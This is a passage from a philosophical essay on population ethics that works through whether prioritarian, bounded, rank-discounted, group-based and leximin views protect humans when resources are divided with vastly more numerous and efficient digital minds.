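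Concavity protects humans from being much worse off than others, but not from becoming poor along with everyone else, even though prioritarianism is concerned only with absolute levels of welfare. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim 2022) quotes Parfit's explanation that what is bad about people being badly off is that they are "worse off than they might have been". This is as true of each digital mind as it is of the humans in our example, and as the stock is spread more thinly, all their claims become more urgent together. With an Atkinson function, halving everybody's welfare multiplies every weight by the same factor, 2^γ, so the humans gain no advantage over the digital minds from becoming poorer.

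Kolm–Pollak functions are even worse for humans under scarcity. The transfer rule becomes k > e^(β(d − h)), so the best division leaves a fixed difference of ln(k)/β between the two levels, unless the humans reach zero first. For β = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the difference is 69 units. With 10 trillion digital minds, the humans end up at about 6 and the digital minds at about 75. Once there are about 11.6 trillion, the whole stock can raise the digital minds to at most 69, so the humans get nothing. For β = 0.05, the humans already get nothing with 10 trillion. An Atkinson function never leaves the humans with nothing, because its weight on a gain grows without limit as the recipient's level approaches zero.

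That protection depends on treating zero resources as zero welfare, though, and a human dies well before her resources reach zero. Suppose that a human needs 10 units to reach zero welfare, and that a digital mind needs 1/120 as much. The best division would then cover everybody's subsistence first and use the formula to divide the rest. This would help the humans if the stock were large enough to do this, since each human needs far more to subsist. But 10 trillion digital minds would need about 833 billion units for subsistence, and the whole stock in our example is 800 billion. Someone's welfare would have to fall below zero, where Atkinson functions don't give sensible results.

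Humans' share of the stock can fall without their welfare falling if the stock grows too. If the stock grows in step with the number of digital minds, each human's level settles at k^(1 − 1/γ) times the stock per digital mind. In our example, that level would be about 2.5 for γ = 2, and 80 under leximin. There is some reason to expect growth, because digital minds would work. But Shulman and Bostrom also describe a future in which natural resources become the limiting factor, wages fall towards the cost of running a machine, and continued population growth makes claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". The fixed-stock formula fits that future better than the growing-stock one.

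### Diminishing returns to resources

So far we have assumed that each extra unit of resources adds as much welfare as the one before. This is unrealistic for humans, since a second house adds less to most people's welfare than the first. The transfer rule still works if we let k stand for how much more the next unit would add to a digital mind's welfare than to a human's, but k now changes as we transfer resources.

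Suppose only the humans have diminishing returns, and a human with x units of resources has a welfare of 10√x. A human with 100 units still has a welfare of 100, but a human with one unit has a welfare of 10 instead of 1. A digital mind still gets 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of resources. With 10 trillion digital minds and the same stock as before, the best divisions are as follows.

| γ | Human share, constant returns | Human level | Human share, diminishing returns | Human level |
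|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.04% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.5% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 17% | 17 | 5% | 22 |
| Leximin limit | 44% | 44 | 31% | 55 |

The humans get a smaller share but live better on it, because a small amount of resources now does them more good than before and there is less reason to give them more. Even a utilitarian would now leave them something, since the first resources a human receives do more good than they would for a digital mind. The amount would be small, and each human would end up at about 0.05.

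The human share changes considerably if digital minds have the same kind of diminishing returns as humans. If welfare rises with the square root of resources for both, and a digital mind has a thousand times the welfare of a human with the same resources, the human share is 7% for γ = 2, 89% for γ = 5 and 99.9% under leximin. A digital mind now needs only a millionth of a human's resources to be equally well off, so raising 10 trillion of them to the human level takes very little of the stock.

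Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what digital minds would do with extra hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a digital mind could use it to run faster, with nearly constant returns at low speeds and smaller returns close to the limits of technology. If so, returns would be nearly constant when the minds are numerous and each has little hardware, which is when the humans most need returns to diminish.

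Diminishing returns slow the decline in each human's wellbeing, but with a fixed stock of resources it still tends to zero as the number of digital minds grows. If humans have diminishing returns and digital minds have constant returns, a thousandfold increase in the number of digital minds lowers each human's wellbeing about a hundredfold at γ = 2, compared with nearly a thousandfold if both have constant returns.

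### A small reserve for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: (A) humans get everything, (B) super-beneficiaries get everything, or (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. They say C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian. From an ordinary human perspective, they think C may be "90+% as desirable" as A, because an economy with digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. They therefore find it attractive to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C.

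The two percentages assume very different returns to resources. The utilitarian figure treats digital welfare as roughly proportional to resources. The human figure implies that humans would lose at most a tenth of what they care about if their resources were cut to one ten-thousandth, so each tenfold cut could remove, on average, no more than about 2.6% of the remaining value. Returns would have to diminish far faster than under a square-root function, which could be plausible only for people who start out extremely rich. If the total were 10,000 times what humanity has now, 0.01% of it would equal humanity's current resources.

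Assuming constant returns, a prioritarian with γ of 1 or more would prefer C to both alternatives, since A leaves the digital minds with zero and B leaves the humans with zero. But with 10 trillion digital minds and k = 1,000, C's 0.01% is the best human share only if γ is about 0.77, and anyone who gives more priority to the worse off should want humans to have more. If there are enough digital minds, the same person should want humans to have less than 0.01%. Under leximin, this happens once there are more than about 80 quadrillion digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's reserve is a fixed percentage, so it doesn't adjust to the number of digital minds.

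Shulman and Bostrom defend the reserve as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect different moral views, a response to game-theoretic considerations, or simply realpolitik. None of these reasons depends on priority for the worse off, and Shulman and Bostrom allow that the reserve may not be optimal according to fundamental moral theory. They also think it is easier to describe such a future than to stop either side from trampling the other later, when the digital minds may be far more numerous.

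Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the example and suggest several minimum levels for humans, with a weaker case for each more generous one. They suggest that everybody should at least have a fantastically good life. Beyond that, perhaps each person should have a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, which comes to 0.0008% for eight billion people. Or perhaps existing humanity should control something like 10%. In our constant-returns example with 10 trillion digital minds, a prioritarian would need a γ of about 3.5 to favour giving humans 10%. With more than 72 trillion digital minds, even leximin would give humans less than 10%.

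Only the guarantee of a fantastically good life directly rules out shared poverty. A fixed stock can't provide such a life for an unlimited number of minds, so guaranteeing it to everyone requires limiting how many there are. Bostrom and Shulman say that a universal safety net would likewise require regulating reproduction, in the short run as well as the very long run. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by arguing that we would impose them on ourselves if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. The limits have to be in place before the minds are created, because once 10 trillion digital minds exist, a prioritarian has to divide the stock among all of them.

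## Limiting how much one mind can count

Regulating reproduction would limit how many digital minds there are. A prioritarian could also limit how much moral value any one of them can have, by choosing a bounded priority function. Such a function always rises with welfare, approaching an upper limit but never reaching it. For example, g(w) = w/(w + 50) is 0 at welfare level 0, one half at level 50 and two thirds at level 100, and it stays below 1 however good the life. Stroppa calls this kind of view Asymptotic Prioritarianism.

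### The Monstrous Conclusion

Stroppa wants the limit in order to avoid what he calls the Monstrous Conclusion, which says that for any population, there is a better population consisting of just one individual. Ranking outcomes by total welfare implies that a world containing only one sufficiently happy being, the Monster, would be better than a world of a hundred billion people with excellent lives, free of pain and malice. Ranking them by average welfare gives the same result, since the Monster's welfare is the average in its own world.

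Nozick's utility monster takes resources from people who end up badly off, so we can object to the harm or to the inequality. In Stroppa's case, nobody is harmed, because the two worlds need not have any members in common, and there is no inequality in the lone being's world. Stroppa still finds the conclusion almost impossible to believe, which suggests that harm and inequality don't fully explain what is wrong with Nozick's monster.

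Parfit set the utility monster aside because we can't imagine its life. Stroppa replies that we can't really imagine the vast populations in Parfit's own examples either. In both cases, we can still understand the claim that no amount of welfare, or no number of people, would be enough.

### Two conditions on priority

Stroppa grants that an upper limit has drawbacks, but argues that prioritarians have already accepted something similar. He starts from the idea that priority should do more than break ties. For example, we should be willing to take 101 units from someone at level 1,000 to give 100 units to someone at 10, and to take 101 from someone at 100,000 to give 100 to someone at 1,000. In general, for some multiplier above 1 (here 1.01), any benefit to a worse-off person should count for more than a benefit that many times as large to someone sufficiently better off.

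Some priority functions, such as w + √w, don't meet this demand. Its slope keeps falling as w increases but never drops below 1, so it gives benefits to the very well off almost exactly the weight that utilitarianism does. Stroppa would call someone who used it a prioritarian in name only.

If we do accept the demand, we can apply it repeatedly. A benefit of 100 units counts for more than 101 units to someone better off, which counts for more than 102.01 units to someone better off still, and so on. After 695 steps, the last benefit is more than a thousand times as large as the first and still counts for less. With enough steps, we can exceed any multiple. Stroppa calls this result the Trade-off Condition: for any benefit to a worse-off person and any multiple of it, there is some higher level of well-being at which the multiplied benefit counts for less.

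Asymptotic Prioritarianism implies something stronger, the Absolute Priority Condition: for any benefit to a worse-off person, there is some higher level at which no benefit, however large, would count for as much. In symbols, let b be the benefit, u the level of the worse-off person, v a level above u, and r a multiplier greater than 1. Both conditions use the same inequality:

g(u + b) − g(u) > g(v + rb) − g(v).

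They differ only in the order of the quantifiers, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some":

- Trade-off Condition: ∀r ∀b ∀u ∃v
- Absolute Priority Condition: ∀b ∀u ∃v ∀r

In the first, the higher level can depend on the multiplier, whereas in the second, one level has to work for every multiplier.

Keeping a human at 50 instead of 10 is a benefit with u = 10 and b = 40. With the logarithm, it outweighs a benefit a thousand times as large if the other recipient starts above 10,000. For a benefit a million times as large, that starting level must exceed 10 million. Each multiple has a high enough level, but no single level works for every multiple, so the logarithm meets the first condition but not the second. With w/(w + 50), a starting level of 100 works for every multiple.

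Stroppa argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion has to accept something close to the stronger condition. Suppose no Monster, however happy, would be better than a certain population. Now imagine the same people with lives so miserable that some Monster would be better. We can restore their original welfare through a finite series of small benefits, each to one person. At each step, we also raise the Monster's welfare by an enormous amount. The Monster's world is better at the start but not at the end, so at some step, the small benefit to one person must have added at least as much value as the enormous benefit to the Monster. This is true however large we make the Monster's benefits.

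The argument establishes this only for some benefit at some level, whereas the Absolute Priority Condition covers every benefit at every level. Stroppa accepts the general version because restricting it would require a threshold between the levels where it holds and the levels where it doesn't. For a prioritarian sum, there is a more direct reason. If g always rises but has an upper limit, then for any given benefit to a worse-off person, there is a level above which the value left to gain is less than that benefit would add. If g has no upper limit, a large enough benefit to the better-off person always outweighs it. A prioritarian sum therefore meets the condition exactly when its priority function is bounded.

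Stroppa makes the limit sound attractive by asking whether, before we feed a hungry child, we need to know how much Scrooge McDuck could gain from the same resources. It is less attractive when the benefit to the worse-off person is tiny. With w/(w + 50), raising a human from 10 to 10.1 matters more than any benefit to one mind at about 36,000. Someone who dislikes leximin for ignoring the size of benefits might dislike this too. But under leximin the human's gain would outweigh benefits to any number of such minds, while here large enough gains to just two of them would outweigh it.

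### One mind and very many

In the standard case, a human who falls from 50 to 10 drops from 1/2 to 1/6 on this function, a loss of 1/3. A digital mind at level 100 already has a moral value of 2/3, so even rising without limit would add less than 1/3, and its gain could never outweigh one human's fall. A mind that starts at zero can gain more, but always less than three such humans lose together. The function therefore protects eight billion humans very strongly against a single super-beneficiary.

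An upper limit does much less against many minds with small gains. A digital mind that rises from 100 to 100.1 adds about 0.000222, so 1,501 of them match one human's loss, and about 12 trillion match the losses of all eight billion humans. The logarithm's break-even number is slightly higher, at 13 trillion, even though the logarithm has no upper limit. In the standard case, the break-even number depends on how much the function rises between 100 and 100.1 compared with how far it drops between 50 and 10, not on whether it eventually levels off.

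Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, separates the two problems. In "Large Benefits Win", a large enough benefit to a fixed group can outweigh any harm to the worse off, and in "Numbers Win", tiny benefits to enough people can outweigh it. Nojoumian proves that a continuous prioritarian view avoids the first problem exactly when its function has an upper limit, and acknowledges that the second remains.

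Many of the functions prioritarians already use are bounded, including, as Nojoumian points out, every Kolm–Pollak function and every Atkinson function with γ above 1. For γ = 2, the function −1/w rises towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. Someone who chose γ = 2 or γ = 5 to protect humans has already adopted the limit, and the break-even numbers for those functions already include any effect it has.

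The limit does guarantee that outweighing the humans takes some minimum number of digital minds. If c is the upper limit, a mind at level d can't add more than c − g(d), however much it gains. Dividing the total human loss by this amount gives the number of minds below which their gains can't outweigh that loss. The table compares that number with the usual break-even number for digital minds that start at 100.

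| Priority function | Minds needed if each gains 0.1 | Minds needed if each can gain without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 6.3 trillion | 1 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 13 trillion | 1 |
| w/(w + 50) | 12 trillion | Just over 8 billion |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | 64 trillion | Just over 64 billion |
| Kolm–Pollak, β = 0.05 | 125 trillion | About 620 billion |
| Atkinson, γ = 5 | 20,000 trillion | About 80 trillion |

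The contrast between bounded and unbounded functions is a little misleading in practice. Under the logarithm, a single digital mind can outweigh all eight billion human losses, but only by reaching a welfare level with about 5.6 billion digits. Under the square root, it would have to reach about 10²¹, which is also far beyond anything we have reason to expect. But if only one human loses, the digital mind only has to rise from 100 to 500 under the logarithm, or to about 193 under the square root.

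A bounded function can also protect humans less than an unbounded one when resources are scarce. In the earlier example, a fixed stock was divided among eight billion humans and 10 trillion digital minds that were a thousand times as efficient. The humans got 0.08% of it under the logarithm, but they get nothing under w/(w + 50). With that function, a gain at level 0 has only about seven times the weight of a gain at level 80, which is much too little to offset a thousandfold difference in efficiency.

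Stroppa recognises that if we add up bounded values across populations of different sizes, enough lives that are barely worth living will be better than any population of excellent lives. To avoid this, he suggests combining the limit with a critical level, so that adding a life improves an outcome only if the life is better than that level. But this doesn't help in the standard case, because the same minds exist under both options. We would subtract the same amount from both scores, and the break-even number would still be 12 trillion.

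We could instead limit the total value of all the small gains, so that additional recipients eventually add almost nothing. Nojoumian notes that this would stop small gains from outweighing large ones just because there are more of them, but would make the importance of helping you depend on how many others need help. Saving you from a danger would matter less if millions of people faced it than if hundreds did. This dependence violates separability, a principle Stroppa wants to keep.

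### A flat ceiling

A function that stops rising at some level keeps separability. Suppose g is w/(w + 50) up to level 60 and constant above that. Then no number of digital minds living above level 60 can outweigh even one human's loss, but only because gains above that level count for nothing.

Losses above the ceiling count for nothing either. If all eight billion humans lived at 100, reducing them to 60 would not make the outcome worse, even if nobody gained from it. The ceiling protects humans from becoming badly off, but only by giving up any protection for humans who are doing well.

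The view isn't prioritarian by the usual definition, which requires g to keep rising and keep flattening at every level. Above the ceiling g is flat, so the view gives no reason to transfer welfare from someone at 1,000 to someone at 70. A bounded function like w/(w + 50) meets both requirements, because its slope keeps falling but never reaches zero.

A ceiling of 60 doesn't protect the humans from gains that occur below it. About 2.6 trillion digital minds rising from 20 to 20.1 would still outweigh the humans' losses, and this is fewer than the 3.2 trillion required under utilitarianism. Lowering the ceiling to 20 would exclude those gains, but it would also exclude the first thirty units of each human's loss. To count the humans' losses in full, the ceiling must be at or above their starting level. Such a ceiling can fully protect them only from digital minds who are already at least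 as well off as the humans were at the start.

Another problem is that a tiny difference in welfare level can change the verdict. About 6.4 trillion digital minds outweigh the humans if they rise from 59.9 to 60, but no number does if they rise from 60 to 60.1. Stroppa objects to thresholds because two people on either side of one can be almost equally well off, and he doubts that any level of welfare could plausibly mark such a difference.

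We can make the change less abrupt by letting the slope fall gradually to zero. For example, we can use g(w) = 1 − (1 − w/60)² up to its maximum at 60 and hold it constant after that. It would then take about 1,900 trillion digital minds rising from 59.9 to 60 to outweigh the humans, so gains near the ceiling count for very little. But a gain of 0.1 for one mind at 59.9 would still count for more than any benefit to any number of minds at 60. Smoothing the function therefore doesn't answer Stroppa's objection or remove the indifference above the ceiling.

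A second score that only breaks ties can remove some of that indifference, as in prioritarianism with a lexical threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes a version of sufficientism, the view that what matters most is whether people have enough. This version ranks outcomes first by a prioritarian sum that counts welfare only up to the threshold, then breaks ties by the unweighted total of welfare above it.

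The philosopher Roger Crisp proposed setting the threshold where compassion ends, since we feel compassion for the poor but not for the rich when they have less than the super-rich. In reply, the entry gives an example in which welfare is proportional to length of life and the threshold is a life of 100 years. Half the population could live for 300 years and the other half for 100, or everybody could live for 200. Many of us would think the equal outcome better, but Crisp's kind of view ranks the two outcomes equally. A flat ceiling without the second score would even rank them equally with one where everybody lived for only 100 years.

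Humans above the threshold get no priority over digital minds who are also above it. Suppose the threshold is 60, and humans fall from 100 to 60 while digital minds rise from 100 to 100.1. The two outcomes tie on the first score, so the second score, a simple total, decides between them. It takes only 3.2 trillion digital minds to outweigh the humans, the same number as under utilitarianism.

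## Weights that depend on rank or on group

Every function considered so far values each individual separately, so the trillionth digital mind to gain 0.1 adds as much as the first. If extra minds are to add less and less, the weight on a gain has to depend on something besides the recipient's own welfare level, such as the recipient's rank in the whole population or the total welfare of the recipient's group.

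### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose a rule based on rank, mainly for choices such as climate policy that affect how many people will exist. Line everybody up from worst off to best off, then multiply each successive person's value by a further factor of b, a number between 0 and 1. If the same minds exist either way, an outcome scores

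b × u(w₁) + b² × u(w₂) + … + b^N × u(w_N),

where w₁ is the lowest welfare level, w_N is the highest, and u is any continuous, rising function. (The full formula also subtracts a critical level, which cancels out here.) The rule is impartial, since whoever comes first in the line gets the largest weight. As b approaches 1, its verdicts approach those of an ordinary sum of u, and as b approaches 0, they approach those of leximin.

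To see what rank does by itself, let u(w) = w. In the standard case, the H humans fill the first H places both before and after the policy, and the D digital minds fill the rest. Each human loses L and each digital mind gains e. Adding up the two geometric series and dropping the factor they share, we find that the policy makes things worse when

L(1 − b^H) > e × b^H × (1 − b^D).

However many digital minds there are, 1 − b^D stays below 1, so the right-hand side never reaches e × b^H. The human loss therefore prevails against any number of digital minds if

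b^H < L/(L + e).

With L = 40 and e = 0.1, the fraction is 0.9975. For eight billion humans, b must be below about 1 − 3.1 × 10⁻¹³.

| 1 − b | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 3.2 trillion |
| 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.9 trillion |
| 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.1 trillion |
| 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 11 trillion |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | None |

This discount is surprisingly small. In the last row, the best-off human still counts 99.7% as much as the worst-off. The discount works because the weights of even infinitely many individuals add up to only about 1/(1 − b). When 1 − b is 3.1 × 10⁻¹³, that total is about 3.2 trillion, the number of digital minds needed to outweigh the humans if each mind counts at full weight.

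If u is concave, even weaker rank weighting is enough. With u(w) = −1/w, b only has to be below about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Rank discounting limits how much the number of digital minds matters, but not how much the size of each mind's gain matters. If each digital mind gained 40 instead of 0.1, b would have to be below about 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹¹ to protect the humans. For any given b, large enough gains outweigh the humans' loss unless u has an upper limit.

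Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, studies a broader family of rules, in which each rank can have its own function. Some of these rules don't give humans the same guarantee. If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is a break-even number of digital minds. That number has more than 4,000 digits, so humans are still protected in practice. But these weights give the worst-off human eight billion times the weight of the best-off human, even when their lives are almost equally good.

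### Protection only in large numbers

The very mild discount protects eight billion humans because their weights add up, but it does almost nothing for a smaller group. If b is 1 − 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ and only a million humans fall from 50 to 10 while the rest stay at 50, about 401 million digital minds are enough to outweigh their loss. That is 401 per harmed human, compared with 400 under utilitarianism.

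The size of the whole population also matters, even if the proportions stay the same. With b at 1 − 10⁻¹³, four trillion digital minds outweigh eight billion humans. If we multiply both populations by ten, no number of digital minds could outweigh the humans. The result changes at about 25 billion humans. Asheim and Zuber prove more generally that if we keep copying a whole population, the ranking of outcomes eventually matches leximin's.

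Asheim and Zuber defend this dependence on population size in a later paper, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018). They argue that the principle that copying everybody the same number of times shouldn't change which outcome is better may not be so appealing once population size can vary. They may be right, but the dependence makes it hard to know what b should be. A b chosen to protect today's humans would discount too much for a much larger human population and too little for a single village.

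### Digital minds ranked below humans

So far the humans have been the worst off. If a quadrillion (10¹⁵) digital minds are instead worse off, at level 5, and b stays at 1 − 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, each human's weight is about 10⁻¹³⁹ times that of the worst-off digital mind. A gain of a trillionth of a trillionth of a unit for every digital mind would then easily outweigh every human's fall from 50 to 10.

A concave priority function also favours digital minds at level 5, but it does so because they are much worse off than the humans. Rank weights would favour the digital minds just as strongly if they lived at 9.9. The humans' interests would still count for almost nothing against theirs, even though the digital minds would be almost as well off as the humans after the fall.

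If the digital minds start at 20, the humans begin above them and end below them. As long as the humans are behind a quadrillion digital minds in the line, their losses have almost no weight, so only their fall from 20 to 10 counts. The policy is then an improvement, even though the same b fully protects the humans against digital minds at 100. Protecting the humans against digital minds that start at 20 would take a discount about four times as large.

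Large populations may already exist at the bottom of the line. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any time. If insects have welfare and their lives rank below ours, a rule with this b would give human interests essentially no weight whenever they conflict with those of insects as a whole.

Pivato calls a related problem "excess egalitarianism". Suppose that enough people have satisfactory lives at level 100 and fifty people live at 99. If the weights have a finite total, raising the fifty to 100 can be better than adding a trillion people at level 1,000,000. His example creates new people, but the difficulty is the same one, since anyone far enough along the line has almost no weight. (Rank-weighted views also have trouble with mild priority at small stakes, as we will see later.)

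### Unaffected people and Egyptology

Rank discounting violates separability, except when the unaffected individuals are at the bottom or top of the ranking from worst off to best off. Unaffected individuals who are worse off than everybody else multiply all the other weights by the same factor, which cancels out when outcomes are compared. Those who are better off than everybody else don't change anyone's rank. Unaffected individuals in the middle change the relative weights, because they move only the people above them further up the ranking.

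The result in the standard case can depend on individuals whom the choice doesn't affect. With b at 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹³, 11 trillion digital minds are enough to outweigh the humans. Suppose we then learn that more than about 132 billion individuals, all long dead, had lives between levels 50 and 100. Including them in the ranking moves the digital minds so far along it that no number of digital minds can outweigh the humans, even though nobody's gain or loss has changed.

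Parfit raised this kind of objection against ranking outcomes by average welfare. If the ancient Egyptians had the best lives in history, adding more flourishing people today could only lower the average, so we would need to study Egyptology before deciding whether humanity should continue. Pivato gives other examples from the economic literature, in which the welfare of Euclid, or of a lost colony on another planet, affects what we ought to do on Earth. He adds that the lives of Palaeolithic hunter-gatherers, and perhaps of Neanderthals, would matter too. This last worry is less serious with Asheim and Zuber's geometric weights, since lives worse than any that our choice affects don't change how the options rank.

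The obvious response is to leave some people out of the line, but Pivato finds a problem with each way of doing this:

- If we include only those whom a choice affects, one choice can be best for Earth and another best for the colony, while the two together are worse than the alternatives.
- If we include only present and future people, as Asheim and Zuber prefer in their 2018 paper, the better option can change when somebody dies. Pivato's example is David Bowie.
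- If we include everyone we know about, an archaeological discovery can change today's policy.
- If we include everyone after a fixed date, the date is arbitrary.

So he accepts that unknown lives matter morally. He proposes treating them like any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities to how many there are and how well they went, then maximising expected value. Each person's weight becomes an average over the places they might occupy in the line.

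This is at least consistent, but it makes the choice depend heavily on guesses about distant populations. Pivato therefore suggests keeping the weights at different ranks as similar as possible, so that it hardly matters whether somebody is 100th or 10,000th, and using a concave function to express concern for the worse off instead. In the standard case, this removes the humans' protection, because if the weights barely fall over trillions of places, trillions of digital minds get nearly full weight and the result is close to the ordinary prioritarian sum.

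Other views that give up separability may not help the humans either. Tarsney and Thomas prove that various egalitarian views converge with prioritarianism as the unaffected population grows, so a large enough number of digital minds could again outweigh the humans.

### Would a prioritarian replace humanity?

Frank Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) instead gives priority to groups. Hong asks how we should divide resources between our descendants and future AI systems that are far better at turning resources into welfare. He assumes that only welfare has value and that we ought to do whatever has the best consequences. He doesn't think other moral theories are obviously wrong, but he wants people who reject them to also have a reason to keep humanity going.

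Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten AI lives, each with a hundred times as much welfare. Under a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, swapping one happy human for ten such AI systems always makes a population better. If we accept this principle and swap out a hundred humans one at a time, each step is an improvement, so by transitivity the population with no humans is best.

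Ordinary prioritarianism supports all these swaps. If welfare is weighted by taking its square root, a human at level 50 contributes about 7 to the score, and ten AI systems at 5,000 contribute about 707. A more concave function shrinks the difference between the human and each AI system, but there are still ten AI systems. Hong points out that even if welfare above the human maximum had no value, ten lives at that maximum would be better than one.

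Hong's argument goes beyond the standard case because it concerns choices that change who exists. The threat is that each new generation would contain fewer humans, and a prioritarian would have no objection. The argument doesn't show that a prioritarian would take everything from humans who are already alive. When we divided a fixed stock among the same minds, the humans received something under every Atkinson function, however little.

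### Priority for groups

Hong's alternative, Group Prioritarianism, applies the concave function to the total welfare of each group and then adds the results:

g(total welfare of AI systems) + g(total welfare of humans).

Hong motivates this view with two cases that don't involve AI. In the first, two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many of us think it would do more good to hire that person. In the second, we can either build a mall that gives 1,000 humans one unit of welfare each per year, or save the habitat of the last 100 polar bears, who would have five units each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but saving the bears may seem better. Hong explains both judgements as fairness towards a group that has less.

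He calculates that if AI systems are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources when g is the square root, and about half when g is the logarithm. If the AI systems were 10,000 times as efficient, the square root would give humans 0.01%, the same share as Shulman and Bostrom's small reserve.

We can get these results from the earlier formula for dividing a fixed stock by treating each group as one recipient. The human share becomes

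1 / (1 + k^(1/γ − 1)),

where k is the AI systems' relative efficiency. The number of digital minds no longer appears. With the logarithm and 10 trillion digital minds, the humans in the earlier example got 0.08% of the stock. Now they get 50%, and they would still get 50% if there were a thousand times as many digital minds.

In the standard case, the policy cuts the human group's total welfare to a fifth and raises the digital group's total by 0.1 percent. With the logarithm, only these proportions matter, so no number of digital minds can outweigh the humans. With the square root, the break-even number is about 4,900 trillion, compared with 6.3 trillion under ordinary prioritarianism.

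But a more concave function produces an absurd result. Let g be −1/w, and suppose there is just one digital mind, whose welfare rises from 100 to 100.1. The digital group's value goes up by about 0.00001. The human group's total welfare is vast even after the policy, so its value falls by only 0.00000000001. One digital mind's tiny gain therefore outweighs a loss of 40 units for each of eight billion humans, by about a million to one. With more digital minds, their group would have more total welfare and a weaker claim, and the humans would prevail once there were about a million digital minds. The view protects humans from a large digital population by treating a small one as extremely disadvantaged, even though its members live twice as well as the humans did before the policy.

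### Hong's replies to objections

Hong discusses a case of this kind, which he calls "Neglect the masses". A handful of very well-off royals share the world with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the masses or add one person with an okay life to the royal group. If the masses are numerous enough, their total welfare is enormous, so a sufficiently concave g favours adding the extra royal.

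His first reply is to measure a group's welfare differently, for example with a view on which, as a group grows, extra members add less and average welfare matters more. He admits that such views have their own problems. His second reply is to accept the verdict. He argues that always favouring the masses might require us to give everything to insects, while always favouring the groups with the highest average welfare would require us to give everything to AI systems. He presents Group Prioritarianism as a middle ground and writes that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival".

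That reply is hard to accept when the masses are digital minds. With the logarithm and fixed stock from before, humans get half of everything and live at level 50, while a quadrillion digital minds share the other half and live at 0.4. A unit of resources would produce a thousand times as much welfare for the digital minds as for the humans, and the digital minds are more than a hundred times worse off. On the group view, moving that unit from the humans to the digital minds would still make things worse. An ordinary prioritarian or a follower of leximin would move it.

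Hong also considers a version of the Egyptology objection. Suppose Asim and Brandon are equally well off, and we can give one of them a chocolate bar. If Asim is Egyptian and ancient Egyptians had a golden age, Asim's group may have more total welfare, so Brandon should get the bar. Hong replies that this is less damaging than Parfit's case, because it doesn't imply that benefiting anyone or continuing a group's existence makes the world worse. He counts sensitivity to history as an advantage, since it explains why we might owe reparations to a group whose members are no longer badly off. This is a fair point about past oppression, but a golden age is different because Asim neither caused it nor gained from it.

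### Who counts as one group?

All of these results depend on how we divide individuals into groups. If each individual is a separate group, Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like utilitarianism.

With the logarithm, each group gets an equal share of resources, so the human share is the number of human groups divided by the total number of groups. One human group and one digital group get half each. If the digital minds divide into ten groups, perhaps by manufacturer or design, the humans get 9%. If the humans divide into 200 nations and the digital minds remain one group, the humans get 99.5%.

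Dividing a population into more groups can also count as an improvement in itself. If each group's score is the square root of its welfare, one group with 1,000 units scores 31.6, but two groups with 500 each score 44.7 in total. In Hong's example, a society could raise its score by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To prevent this, he adopts a principle on which populations containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He admits that the oppression then doesn't make things worse either. He considers a weaker principle that would avoid this, but rejects it, partly because it might still permit replacing humanity.

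Hong suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the features that define a group should help to explain large differences in welfare. The difference between humans and highly efficient AI systems passes this test easily. But he doesn't think a group has to pass it. If humans lived among a large population of AI systems with only human-level welfare, he thinks it would still be plausible to treat humans as a distinct minority and give them special priority.

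Hong also denies that we could work out which groups matter before deciding which distributions are better. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which depends on how similar different possible worlds are. We judge that similarity partly by asking which counterfactuals are true, but we can still learn about their logic from the theory. Similarly, Hong thinks we can use our judgements about particular distributions to work out which groups matter.

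This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it limits what we can use the theory to prove. If we recognise humanity as a group because we already think that humans should keep a share, we can't use the group's existence to show that they should. Hong's cases about jobs and polar bears give independent support to caring about groups, but not to treating humanity as one group, and the job case divides humans into several.

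A boundary based on efficiency would be less circular, since efficiency explains why the AI systems have so much more welfare. But it would separate fast digital minds from slow ones, and it might group humans with any digital minds that used resources no more efficiently. To keep all humans on one side and all digital minds on the other even when their welfare and efficiency are the same, we need some reason why being human matters in itself. Prioritarianism was initially attractive because it seemed to protect humans without needing such a reason.

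## Leximin and the dilemma over adding up small gains

Leximin protects the humans in the standard case without giving humans special status. The policy lowers the worst-off level from 50 to 10, so it counts as worse under leximin however many digital minds there are. A change would count as worse even if it raised ten trillion digital minds from 100 to a million and lowered only one human, from 50 to 49.9.

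### When a digital mind is worse off than the humans

Suppose one digital mind has a welfare level of 5, and we can raise it to 5.1 only by lowering all eight billion humans from 50 to 6. Under leximin, this is an improvement because the lowest welfare level rises, even though the humans lose a total of 352 billion units of welfare and the digital mind gains a tenth of a unit.

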